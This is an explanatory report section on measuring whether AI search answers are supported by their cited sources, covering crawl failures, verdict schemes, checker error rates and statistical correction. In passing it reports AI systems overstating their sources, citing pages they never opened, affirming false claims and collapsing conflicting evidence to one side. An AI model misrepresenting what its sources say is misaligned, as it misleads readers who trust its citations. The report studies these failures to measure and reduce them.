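A claim that cites a page now offline should be treated differently from one that cites an invented page. The offline page may have supported the claim, but setting aside a claim with an invented source would excuse the fabrication. Invented addresses are also fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its own links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Some newer systems seldom produce dead links anyway. Onweller and colleagues found one failed link in 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4.

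Other pages exist but block automated access. In a second set of 168,021 addresses, Rao and colleagues were blocked at between 6.6% and 17.0% of them, depending on the model, mostly on academic publishers' sites. An audit with a full browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live. If a crawler skips these pages, scholarly sources will therefore seem not to address the claims that cite them particularly often.

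Paywalls hide part of a page. Xu and colleagues encountered 262 paywalls, on fewer than 1% of pages, and kept the visible text, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. A claim based on a later paragraph may then look unaddressed. They didn't crawl video and social platforms, although about 14% of the Overviews' citations go to such sites and YouTube is the most cited site. Text can also be lost after a page is fetched successfully. Agnoli and colleagues note that software for extracting the main article removes most bylines and "last updated" labels, so the evidence for a claim about who reviewed a page could be missing.

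Finally, a cited page may change after the model writes the answer. Only 48% of claims in Xu and colleagues' Climate category were supported, mainly because many queries were about the weather. Google took current temperatures and chances of rain from weather feeds, and the crawler often visited the cited pages hours or days later. By then a page may show a different temperature, which can produce false contradictions as well as unaddressed claims. School closures caused a similar problem in Jobs & Education, where leaving out 12 Overviews raised support from 77% to 88%.

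Weather has little effect on the overall result. If the 128 Climate Overviews contained the average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the share of claims that were not supported from 11.0% to about 10.3%. Still, an evaluator should save the answer and its cited pages at the same time, because answers change too. When the same query produced Overviews on two different dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

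### How far missing pages could change the result

Xu and colleagues estimated how much the uncrawled video and social pages could matter. Their checker marked 9,449 claims as contradicted or unaddressed, and 5,658 of these (59.9%) came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. A further 1,367 claims were ones on which the sources disagreed, which brings the total not supported to 10,816. If the missing pages supported all 5,658 claims, the rate would fall from 11.0% to

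(10,816 − 5,658) / 98,020 ≈ 5.3%.

This is a very generous assumption. A video that supports a claim doesn't cancel out a page that contradicts it, so at best the sources would disagree. If the missing pages supported only the unaddressed claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

The 59.9% also doesn't show that the missing pages caused these verdicts. If video and social links were spread evenly across the Overviews, about 70% of those with eight citations would contain at least one such link. A better test would compare how often claims fail in Overviews with and without these links. The 5.3% isn't a strict minimum either, because it still includes errors due to paywalls and changed pages.

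### Setting a claim aside as indeterminate

Agnoli and colleagues' program tries up to six methods to get each page, from a direct request to an archived copy, but it still couldn't read 11.7% of the pages that the Overviews cited. They therefore added an indeterminate verdict for statements with at least one cited page that the program couldn't read and no support in the pages it could. Of 24,060 statements, 2,618 (10.9%) received this verdict.

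Suppose a claim cites two pages, but one blocks the crawler and the other doesn't mention the claim. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the claim is unaddressed. Under Agnoli and colleagues' rule, it is indeterminate and is excluded from the support rate. The second verdict describes the evidence better, because the blocked page might have supported the claim.

The rule tends to raise the support rate, however, because a claim with one readable page and one missing page can be counted as supported but never as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues' checker found 47.1% of the scored statements supported. If the indeterminate statements were included, the rate would be 38.8% if none of them were supported and 56.5% if all of them were. Scoring only statements whose cited pages are all readable would avoid this bias, but that sample would contain even fewer claims from sites that block crawlers.

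*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter system, which rejects a claim without checking it if the source can't be retrieved, and reports the reason. This makes sense for deciding what an AI system may use as evidence, where accepting a false claim is often worse than losing a true one. It would be a poor measure of answer quality, because every blocked page would count against the model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, leave such cases unresolved. Their audit looks for answers that fail to disclose a relationship affecting how readers should interpret a source, and it doesn't treat missing evidence as proof that the source is independent. They have tested the procedure only on synthetic records.

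### Statements with no citation

Many factual statements have no citation. Agnoli and colleagues found 4,996 of them, or 20.8% of all statements, compared with 12,175 cited statements that they could score. Headings and conversational text, which don't need a citation, made up another 17.8%.

Evaluators treat uncited facts differently. Gao and colleagues score them 0. Agnoli and colleagues leave them out of the support rate and report their number separately. Xu and colleagues compare every claim with all the cited pages, so their results don't show whether the sentence containing a claim had its own citation. If Agnoli and colleagues had counted uncited facts as failures, their support rate would have been 33.4% instead of 47.1%.

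Leaving uncited facts out of the support rate without reporting their number would reward a system for citing less. Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements, all with citations, and the cited pages support six. The support rate is 60%. If the developer removes the citations from the other four, the rate rises to 100%, although the text is the same. Counting uncited facts as failures keeps the rate at 60%, but the rate then doesn't show whether the four citations are bad or missing. Readers can see that a citation is missing, but they have to open the cited page to spot a bad one.

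## Telling contradicted claims from claims the source does not address

When the cited text doesn't support a claim, the checker has to decide whether the text contradicts the claim or doesn't address it. Checkers often confuse these two verdicts, which call for different repairs.

### A decision procedure

Three questions settle most cases:

1. Does any passage concern the same entity, event and time as the claim? If not, the claim is unaddressed.
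2. Does that passage settle the attribute that the claim is about? If not, the claim is unaddressed.
3. Does the value in the passage agree with the value in the claim? If it does, the claim is supported. If the two can't both be right, the claim is contradicted.

In the invented migraine example, the claim of 3.1 days reaches the third question, where it conflicts with the source's figure of 2.1. The claim about twice-daily dosing stops at the second question.

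The order of the questions matters because two different numbers are easily mistaken for a contradiction. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe a claim that a vaccine candidate cut symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. A fact-checking system retrieved a passage with a figure of 70% and called the claim refuted, but the 70% came from a different arm of the trial. Based on that passage alone, the claim should have been marked unaddressed.

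A source can contradict a claim without mentioning the claimed value. If an answer said that a migraine drug is taken twice daily and the source described it as a monthly injection, the source would contradict the answer. But a different value contradicts a claim only if the attribute can have just one value. A different enrolment figure for a trial contradicts the claimed figure, while a different ticket seller for a concert may not contradict the claimed seller, because a concert can have several.

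### Five labels, three labels and partial support

Xu and colleagues use five labels. The table gives the rule that their annotators followed for each one, with a published example.

| Label | Annotators' rule | Claim and evidence | Verdict in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page literally supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a page has this almost word for word | Supported |
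| Vague | The support requires an inference | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m.; no page gives an end time for 2026 | Supported |
| Ambiguous | Two cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one page has 2023, another 2024 | Disputed between sources |
| Incorrect | A page directly contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a page describes a loop without an orbit | Contradicted |
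| Omitted | No page addresses the substance of the claim | AXS sells Coachella tickets; the pages name other sellers | Unaddressed |

"Vague" is the hardest label to defend as a kind of support. In the Oscars example, one page gives 10:30 p.m. as the end of the 2025 ceremony, and another gives the usual length as three and a half hours. A reader could add that length to the start time and get a fair estimate, but the claim is that the 2026 ceremony is *scheduled* to end then, and no page contains such a schedule.

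The example of "vague" in the checker's prompt is even weaker. The claim is that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, but the reference mentions only "several hardware upgrades" to Apple's latest smartphone. Those upgrades might not include the camera, so the claim is unaddressed under the three questions. It would also fail Rashkin and colleagues' test, because nobody could truthfully say "According to this page, the camera is better."

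Counting every vague claim as unaddressed would raise the headline result, the share of claims not supported, from 11.0% to 15.4%. Some vague claims rest on sound inferences, so a strict reading would probably give a figure between the two.

Other schemes grade how much of a statement a source supports. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) grades support as full, partial or none. In its example, an answer says that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the humidity claim but not the location, so a human assessor marked the citation as partial support. Automatic measures at the time often missed such cases.

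This scheme shows how much of a statement the source supports, but not whether the source contradicts the rest or doesn't address it. "No support" covers both an irrelevant page and one that contradicts the statement. "Partial support" likewise covers both pages that contradict the remaining details and pages that don't mention them. A page that puts the island in the Indian Ocean would get the same label as a page that gives no location.

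Splitting the answer into atomic claims removes most partial support. The sentence about Macquarie Island becomes a supported claim about humidity and an unaddressed claim about location. Partial support remains possible when a claim still contains two facts, like the NFL Draft claim about Point State Park and Acrisure Stadium. If the cited page mentions only the stadium, "unaddressed" is the better verdict for the whole claim, even though the page confirms part of it and denies none of it, because a reader who accepts the page still has no reason to believe the part about the park. If the page placed all the main events at the stadium, the whole claim would be contradicted. In general, a claim that joins several facts is contradicted if the source contradicts any of them, and supported only if the source supports them all.

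### When a missing item counts as a denial

The cited pages arguably contradict the AXS claim, though it looks like one they simply don't address. They list places to buy Coachella tickets, including the official festival site and StubHub, but not AXS. If that list is complete, AXS doesn't sell the tickets.

That argument depends on the list being complete. Under what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the record is false. This is reasonable for a railway timetable, so a timetable with no 10:15 train contradicts a claim that there is one. But most web pages mention only a few examples, so the assumption is unreasonable for them. AXS may well sell the tickets, and none of the cited pages rules that out.

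The same item missing from a source can therefore lead to different verdicts. Suppose an answer claims that the migraine drug caused kidney failure in two patients. A news article that mentions only liver injuries doesn't address this claim, but a safety table that lists every serious adverse event in the trial, with no kidney failure among them, contradicts it. Words such as "only" and "all" can also show that a list is complete, as in "Tickets are available only from the festival site."

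A checker should assume that a list is incomplete unless the text suggests it is complete. A checker who assumes that lists are complete would mark a large share of unaddressed claims as contradicted, and many of those claims would be true.

### Numbers, dates and cautious wording

Suppose a page gives 412 patients for one trial and 214 for another, and an answer swaps the two. A checker that only matches numbers would accept both claims, because both numbers appear on the page. The page contradicts them, though, since it gives a different figure for each trial. Xu and colleagues instruct the checker in their prompt to make sure that each value belongs to the right entity.

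Swaps are harder to judge when the same detail could be true of both entities. Suppose Ben objects to the budget in a meeting, and an AI assistant's summary attributes the objection to Ana. A full transcript in which Ana never objects contradicts the summary, but brief minutes that record only Ben's objection don't, because Ana might have objected too.

When a claim and its source give the same number at different levels of precision, the verdict depends on which is more precise. If the source gives 412 patients, "about 400" and "more than 400" are both supported. "400 patients" is arguable, because readers usually take a round number as approximate, but its literal meaning conflicts with 412. A workable rule is to round the source's figure to the precision of the claim before comparing them. Under this rule, a source figure of 2.1 fewer headache days supports "two fewer headache days" and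 contradicts "3.1". The rule fails at thresholds, where a result of 49.6% rounds to 50% but contradicts "at least half".

If the source gives "about 400" and the answer gives "412", the claim is unaddressed. The two figures are compatible, but the exact number doesn't follow from the source.

An older page can also seem to contradict a claim about a later event. In the prompt used by Xu and colleagues, one claim is that Python 4.0 came out in January 2026, and the reference reads "There are currently no plans for a Python 4.0 release." The prompt labels the claim incorrect, which is right if the page dates from after January 2026. If the page dates from 2023, it could have been accurate then and the claim could still be true, so the page does not address the claim. A checker could still argue for "contradicted" because the answer cites the page as evidence and a reader who opens it finds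 the opposite. That argument is strongest when neither the page nor the claim has a date. Checkers therefore need the publication date, which text extraction may remove.

Cautious wording causes a similar problem. Suppose a source reads "The drug may reduce headaches", and the answer claims that it does reduce them. The best verdict is unaddressed, because "may" leaves open whether the drug reduces headaches. A lenient checker would accept the claim because both sentences suggest a benefit, and a strict one might call it contradicted because the source's wording is deliberately weaker. The verdict changes if the claim is about the state of the evidence. A source which reports that nobody has yet run a trial contradicts the claim "Trials have proved that the drug reduces headaches".

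### When cited pages disagree

When one page supports a claim and another contradicts it, a checker should first make sure that both pages are about the same thing. The two dates for *Good Grief* might be its cinema and streaming release dates. In another of the prompt's examples, one page places an event in New Orleans and the other places it in New Jersey. If the pages describe different years, only one of them is relevant to the claim.

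If cited pages really do conflict over a claim, the checker could mark it supported, because one page backs it, or contradicted, because another rules it out. The checker could also side with the more recent or more authoritative page, but it would then be judging which source is right as well as what the sources contain. With a separate verdict for conflict, the checker avoids that judgment and tells the reader that the sources disagree.

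Models tend not to return that verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026; not the Xu behind the AI Overviews study) tested this on 150 real-world claims, all of which the dataset's annotators had labeled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The models received the evidence the annotators had collected, so failed searches can't explain the results.

A panel of three models, voting by majority, labeled 18.7% of the claims as simply supported or refuted. Four newer models, tested one at a time, gave these labels to between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims. The prompt included an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, along with three worked examples. With a neutral prompt, the rates for the four models rose to between 59% and 64%.

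One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The models often seem able to detect when evidence conflicts. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked only one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. For claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models did too poorly on the test's validity checks for their answers to be very informative.

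Asking models to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four, but many errors remained. Voting can add errors. In 13 of 27 panel errors, one model had not chosen a side and the other two outvoted it. A rule that returned "conflicting" whenever any model did so cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

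Some of these errors may reflect problems with the labels. Usmanova and colleagues point out that the dataset puts conflicting evidence and selective use of evidence in the same category, but a claim can be misleading even when no two sources disagree. In their comparison, which covered four datasets, no system had an F1 score above 0.22 on this label, on a scale from 0 to 1, and several scored 0.

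### How checkers confuse contradicted and unaddressed claims

A checker can err by labelling too many claims as unaddressed, or by accepting claims that the source contradicts. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) found both errors in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs for Scientific Claim Verification*. They gave three small open models 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each with the five most relevant sentences from its source. The models could answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The sources contradicted 152 of the claims, and the models' verdicts on those were as follows (rounded).

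| Model | "Contradict" (correct) | "Support" | "Not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 21% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 38% | 36% |

Mistral accepted more contradicted claims than it caught. This is the most harmful kind of error, because the answer keeps a claim that its cited source contradicts. Qwen3 rarely made this error, but it was overcautious and labeled 34% of the supported claims "not enough evidence". Llama gave 24% of them the same label.

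These numbers shouldn't be applied to larger models. All the contradicted claims in the test also came from one dataset and all the "not enough evidence" claims from another, so the models may have been responding partly to differences in topic or style.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts safer by adding a small natural language inference model. When its verdict differed from the language model's, the system returned "not enough evidence". With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones. Disagreement between two checkers is a reason to check the claim again, but it doesn't show that the source fails to address it.

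The inference model on its own had the opposite problem. It labelled 978 of the 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims as supported or contradicted, mostly because of how the system combined its scores. For each sentence, the model gave probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality, but the final verdict compared only entailment with contradiction. The system labelled one claim "support" because entailment slightly outweighed contradiction, even though 97% of the weight was on "neutral".

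Usmanova and colleagues found that the distinction between "refutes" and "not enough information" was unclear in all four of their datasets. In the dataset of climate claims checked against Wikipedia, about 30% of the sampled errors involved confusion between the two. One claim was that carbon dioxide levels had been higher in pre-industrial eras, which implied that current warming is natural. The Wikipedia passage didn't address that implication. The dataset's label was "not enough information", and the model answered "refuted". Either could be right, depending on whether one checks the literal claim or its implication, and the guidelines didn't specify which to check. Two AI models reviewed 40 sampled errors from the four datasets, and both classed 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

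A checker's prior knowledge can also distort its verdict. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 real-world claims. It matched the dataset's labels 81% of the time with no evidence, 87% with the annotators' evidence and only 38% with passages from a simple keyword search. A model can therefore judge many claims from memory, and a checker that does this may call a claim supported because it is true, even though the cited page doesn't address it. The 38% may understate how well the model judged the retrieved passages. If they didn't settle a claim, "not enough information" was the right verdict on those passages, but the test would have counted it as an error.

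Invented claims are particularly likely to be labelled unaddressed rather than contradicted. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about a video and cites a moment in it for each claim. To check a claim, one model describes the cited frame without seeing the claim, and an inference model then compares the description with the claim. Some questions had false premises, such as one that asked for the colour of a car in an animated film that has no car. Of the 11 invented claims the checker caught, it labelled seven neutral (unaddressed) and four contradicted, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed most of them.

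This is again because the text is incomplete. The frame shows that there is no car, but a description of it mentions the squirrels and the trees without listing everything that is absent. Web pages are more like the description. A page about a real trial won't contradict every false detail that a model might invent about it. The test was small, with 40 claims about one film, but the explanation doesn't depend on the numbers.

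Kumar had first shown a model both the frame and the claim and asked whether the frame supported the claim. The model's answer was yes for all 40 claims, including the claim that the car was blue.

### Answers that overstate their sources

An answer can also take a finding from its sources and make it stronger or broader. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence. Some of them support at least part of the conclusion, so a checker that stops at the first supporting passage will accept the claim, even though the conclusion as a whole goes further than the evidence.

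Their method therefore searches the cited documents twice for each conclusion, once for evidence that supports it and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model sorts the evidence by topic and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the smoothing is material.

Each of the seven systems tested had material smoothing in at least a fifth of its conclusions on each of the four sets of research questions. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 with web search, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures cover only the reports' main conclusions, which are probably more prone to overstatement than plain statements of fact.

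The scores are also partly subjective. Two people who scored the same 73 claims agreed exactly on 58% of them. One of them gave 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the model scored 3 or higher. The comparison between systems is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns:

- **Unsupported composition:** a report claimed that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep very large models fast. The sources had tested each technique, but never the combination.
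- **Scope expansion:** a report described a whole family of image models as more efficient and less prone to overfitting. The sources showed an advantage in particular comparisons, and the opposite when training data were scarce.
- **Premature closure:** a report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with training on data from different institutions. According to the sources, the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

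The checker can still use the three questions to reach a verdict in these cases. The claim about the combined techniques is unaddressed, because no source settles how they work together. The claim that the method resolves the problem is contradicted, because the sources report that the problem remains. An overstated claim can therefore receive either verdict, so the checker has to compare its strength and scope, as well as its topic, with what the source says.

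One cause may be that the systems seldom read the pages they cite. On the largest question set, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts, which may leave out the qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write new reports with the full documents and instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

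Meeting assistants make similar mistakes. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions about 20 meeting transcripts, using a program that learned which kinds of question caused trouble and asked more of them. They sorted the failures into eight categories. Overconfident paraphrase, unjustified quantification and attributing remarks to the wrong speaker made up more than 60% of the failures. Ordinary users would encounter a different mix of errors, because the program was looking for hard questions. The results still show that a model can overstate a source even when it is given the whole text.

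### What each verdict calls for

When a source contradicts a claim, it usually also provides the correct information, so the system can replace 3.1 days with the source's 2.1. A claim the source does not address, such as "taken twice daily", needs another source or must be removed.

Confusing the two verdicts leads to the wrong repair. If the checker labels the 3.1 days unaddressed, the system may search for a page that supports it and find a different trial in which the figure was 3.1. The error would then stay in the answer with a citation that appears to confirm it. If the checker labels "twice daily" contradicted, the system may delete a true and useful detail that the trial's registry entry would have supported.

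When sources conflict, the answer should normally report both figures and where they come from. Xu points out that more searching can supply missing evidence but can't resolve a conflict by itself, because the model already has both sides. A search may still find a reason to prefer one page, such as a later correction. An overstated claim often needs only a small edit, such as restoring "may" or naming the group of patients in which the result held.

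## Measuring and correcting the checker's errors

Every support rate depends on a checker that makes mistakes. An evaluator can correct the rate if they know how often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims. But evaluators estimate those frequencies from claims that people have checked by hand, and those people also make mistakes.

### Kinds of checker

The checkers that need the least computing power are small classifiers trained to label a claim as supported or unsupported by a document. The best known, MiniCheck, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). HallOumi, which Agnoli and colleagues used on health Overviews, has 8 billion and ran on one consumer graphics card. It gives each sentence a probability of being supported. Agnoli and colleagues counted a sentence as supported if that probability was at least 50%, and a paragraph as supported if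 at least half of its factual sentences were. A paragraph with one supported and one unsupported factual sentence therefore counted as supported.

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list and give it a probability, without writing any text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93.

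A general model such as Astra needs only a prompt to work as a checker. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast in this way. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the general models tested. The best, OpenAI's o1, had an F1 score of 85.3 on claims that combine facts from several documents, compared with 74.9 for MiniCheck. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that a basic prompted model was competitive with specialized detectors.

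Other checkers are agents that search for more evidence before they give a verdict. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built one that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model and 87.2% with GPT-5. Checkers that read only search excerpts, including SAFE and VeriScore, scored 52.5% to 58.5%, often because they rejected claims when their searches failed. The agent cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Unlike the other checkers, these agents check whether the wider literature supports a claim, not whether the cited page does.

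### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Two people checked 100 of the statements that HallOumi had judged for Agnoli and colleagues.

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. HallOumi accepted 51 of 67, or 76.1%. **Specificity** is the share of claims not supported that the checker rejects. HallOumi rejected 30 of 33, or 90.9%. Both figures treat the human verdicts as the truth. HallOumi is strict, since it rejected almost a quarter of the supported claims but accepted only one in 11 of the others.

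HallOumi and the people agreed on 81 statements, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. **Cohen's kappa** adjusts for this. The people accepted 67% of the statements and HallOumi 54%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.67 × 0.54 = 36% of statements and both would reject 0.33 × 0.46 = 15%, so they would agree on 51%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

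(0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.61.

Correcting a support rate requires the checker's sensitivity and specificity. A kappa of 0.61 isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the checker is too strict or too lenient.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

The main shared test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labeled datasets containing 29,320 claims. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for each dataset and then averages the results. Guessing scores 50%. The only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", so the benchmark doesn't test whether a checker can tell claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address.

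MiniCheck led LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* when it opened. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a score of 77.4 for MiniCheck and 78.1 for its own model, which has only 1 billion parameters. By 15 November 2026, decision models held the top five places, with scores from 78.5 to 79.5. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51 for a system that their company sells, which combines three commercial models. The 95% confidence interval for that result, 78.47 to 80.53, includes the scores of all five leading models.

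Scores can also depend heavily on the setup. *ThinknCheck* reports that MiniCheck's balanced accuracy is 50.0, no better than guessing, on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Seo and colleagues reported an F1 score of 89.8 for MiniCheck on a small cleaned sample of the same dataset. The choice of metric is unlikely to explain such a large difference. How each team prepared the data or ran the model probably matters more.

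Two checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and Astra the same 495 claims, and Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%, so Astra is better for keeping unsupported claims out of an answer.

These differences also affect measured support rates. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson found that a decision model had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 67.8%, while a general model had 79.7% and 79.5%. Their balanced accuracy differed by only one point. Suppose both check an answer in which 90% of claims are truly supported. The decision model would report

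0.90 × 89.5% + 0.10 × 32.2% ≈ 84%,

and the general model would report

0.90 × 79.7% + 0.10 × 20.5% ≈ 74%.

Both figures are too low, and they differ by ten points although the answer is the same.

### Correcting a measured rate

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the correction. A checker's "supported" verdicts include the truly supported claims that it accepts and the other claims that it wrongly accepts:

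measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. HallOumi found 47.1% of the scored statements in health Overviews supported, so the corrected rate is

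(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 ≈ 56.7%.

The correction raises the rate because HallOumi rejected many supported statements. If fewer than about 28% of the statements were truly supported, the correction would lower the rate, because HallOumi would wrongly accept more unsupported statements than it would wrongly reject supported ones.

### Why the interval is so wide

Agnoli and colleagues give a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6% for the corrected rate. The interval for the uncorrected rate is much narrower, 46.1% to 48.2%, because that rate comes from 12,175 statements. The corrected rate also depends on HallOumi's sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated from only 100 statements that people checked. The sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 85%, and the specificity from 76% to 97%.

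Small changes in the hand-checked sample can shift the corrected rate substantially. If HallOumi had wrongly accepted six of the 33 unsupported statements instead of three, the corrected rate would be 49.9%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the sensitivity estimate contributes about 64% of the total variance, the specificity estimate about 34%, and the 12,175 automatic verdicts less than 2%. Running HallOumi on more Overviews would therefore hardly narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about 400 hand-checked statements.

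Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then having people check more of whichever kind of claim adds more uncertainty. In one of their examples, getting an interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 hand-checked items without this refinement.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the checker has the same error rates on the hand-checked claims as on all the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its correction, which applies error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs.

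The assumption is riskier when an evaluator measures the error rates on one system and reuses them for another. Suppose that 70% of claims are truly supported in both System A and System B. System A paraphrases its sources heavily, so the checker's sensitivity is 76%. System B stays close to their wording, so sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is 91% for both. The measured support rates are then 55.9% for A and 65.7% for B. If the evaluator corrects both with A's error rates, the result is 70% for A, which is right, but 84.6% for B. The correction widens the false gap between the systems from about 10 points to 15.

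The gap grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. An error in the measured rate is multiplied by about 1.5 when J is 0.67 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case in which AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. When J differs this much, reusing one model's error rates for another can make the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and treating even corrected results with caution when J is low. For cited answers, this means hand-checking claims from every system in a comparison.

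### What 20 correct verdicts can show

To validate their checker, Xu and colleagues drew 20 verdicts for each of their five labels and had two people relabel each one. The final human labels matched 98 of the 100 verdicts, including all 20 for each of the three failure labels ("ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted").

Even if all 20 sampled verdicts for a failure label are correct, the label's true error rate could be as high as about 14%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 20 correct verdicts would still be 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5%. If the three failure labels have similar error rates, the 60 correct verdicts together lower the upper limit on the error rate to about 5%.

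The sample also can't be used directly in the correction, because Xu and colleagues sampled by verdict. Their sample shows how often a given verdict is right, but estimating sensitivity and specificity requires either sampling claims without regard to the verdict or reweighting the sample by how common each verdict is. Reweighting would rely heavily on the 20 sampled "clear" verdicts, which would have to represent 82,933 claims, including most of any contradicted claims that the checker missed.

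The checker was too generous in one of those 20 "clear" verdicts. If the right label was "vague", the share of claims not supported stays at 11%, because both labels count as support. If it was a failure label and the sample is typical, about 4,100 claims marked "clear" were not supported, which would raise the share to about 15%. A single error is too little evidence to choose between these two possibilities.

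The annotators also worked from the same references that the checker matched to each claim, so they probably would not have noticed if the checker had missed relevant text on another page.

### Why rare verdicts are fragile

Suppose an answer engine produces 10,000 claims, and the cited sources contradict 2% of them. The checker catches 90% of the contradicted claims and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

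| | Claims | Flagged as contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Truly contradicted | 200 | 180 |
| Not contradicted | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

About a third of the flags (98 of 278) are false, even though the checker is right on almost 99% of all claims, because claims that aren't contradicted outnumber contradicted ones 49 to 1. As a result, the measured contradiction rate is 2.8%, while the true rate is 2%.

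The formula corrects this if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly, but a small mistake in those rates can distort the result. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of the claims that are not contradicted and the evaluator believed it was 2%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, less than half the true figure. To tell 1% from 2%, the evaluator has to hand-check many hundreds of claims that are not contradicted.

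Xu and colleagues' checker seems to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of claims. It marked 2,609 claims as "incorrect", and even if 14% of those flags were false, that would be about 365 false flags among more than 95,000 other claims, or 0.4%. The validation provides much less evidence about how many contradictions the checker missed. If it caught only half, the true contradiction rate would be roughly twice the published 2.7%.

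### When the human labels are wrong

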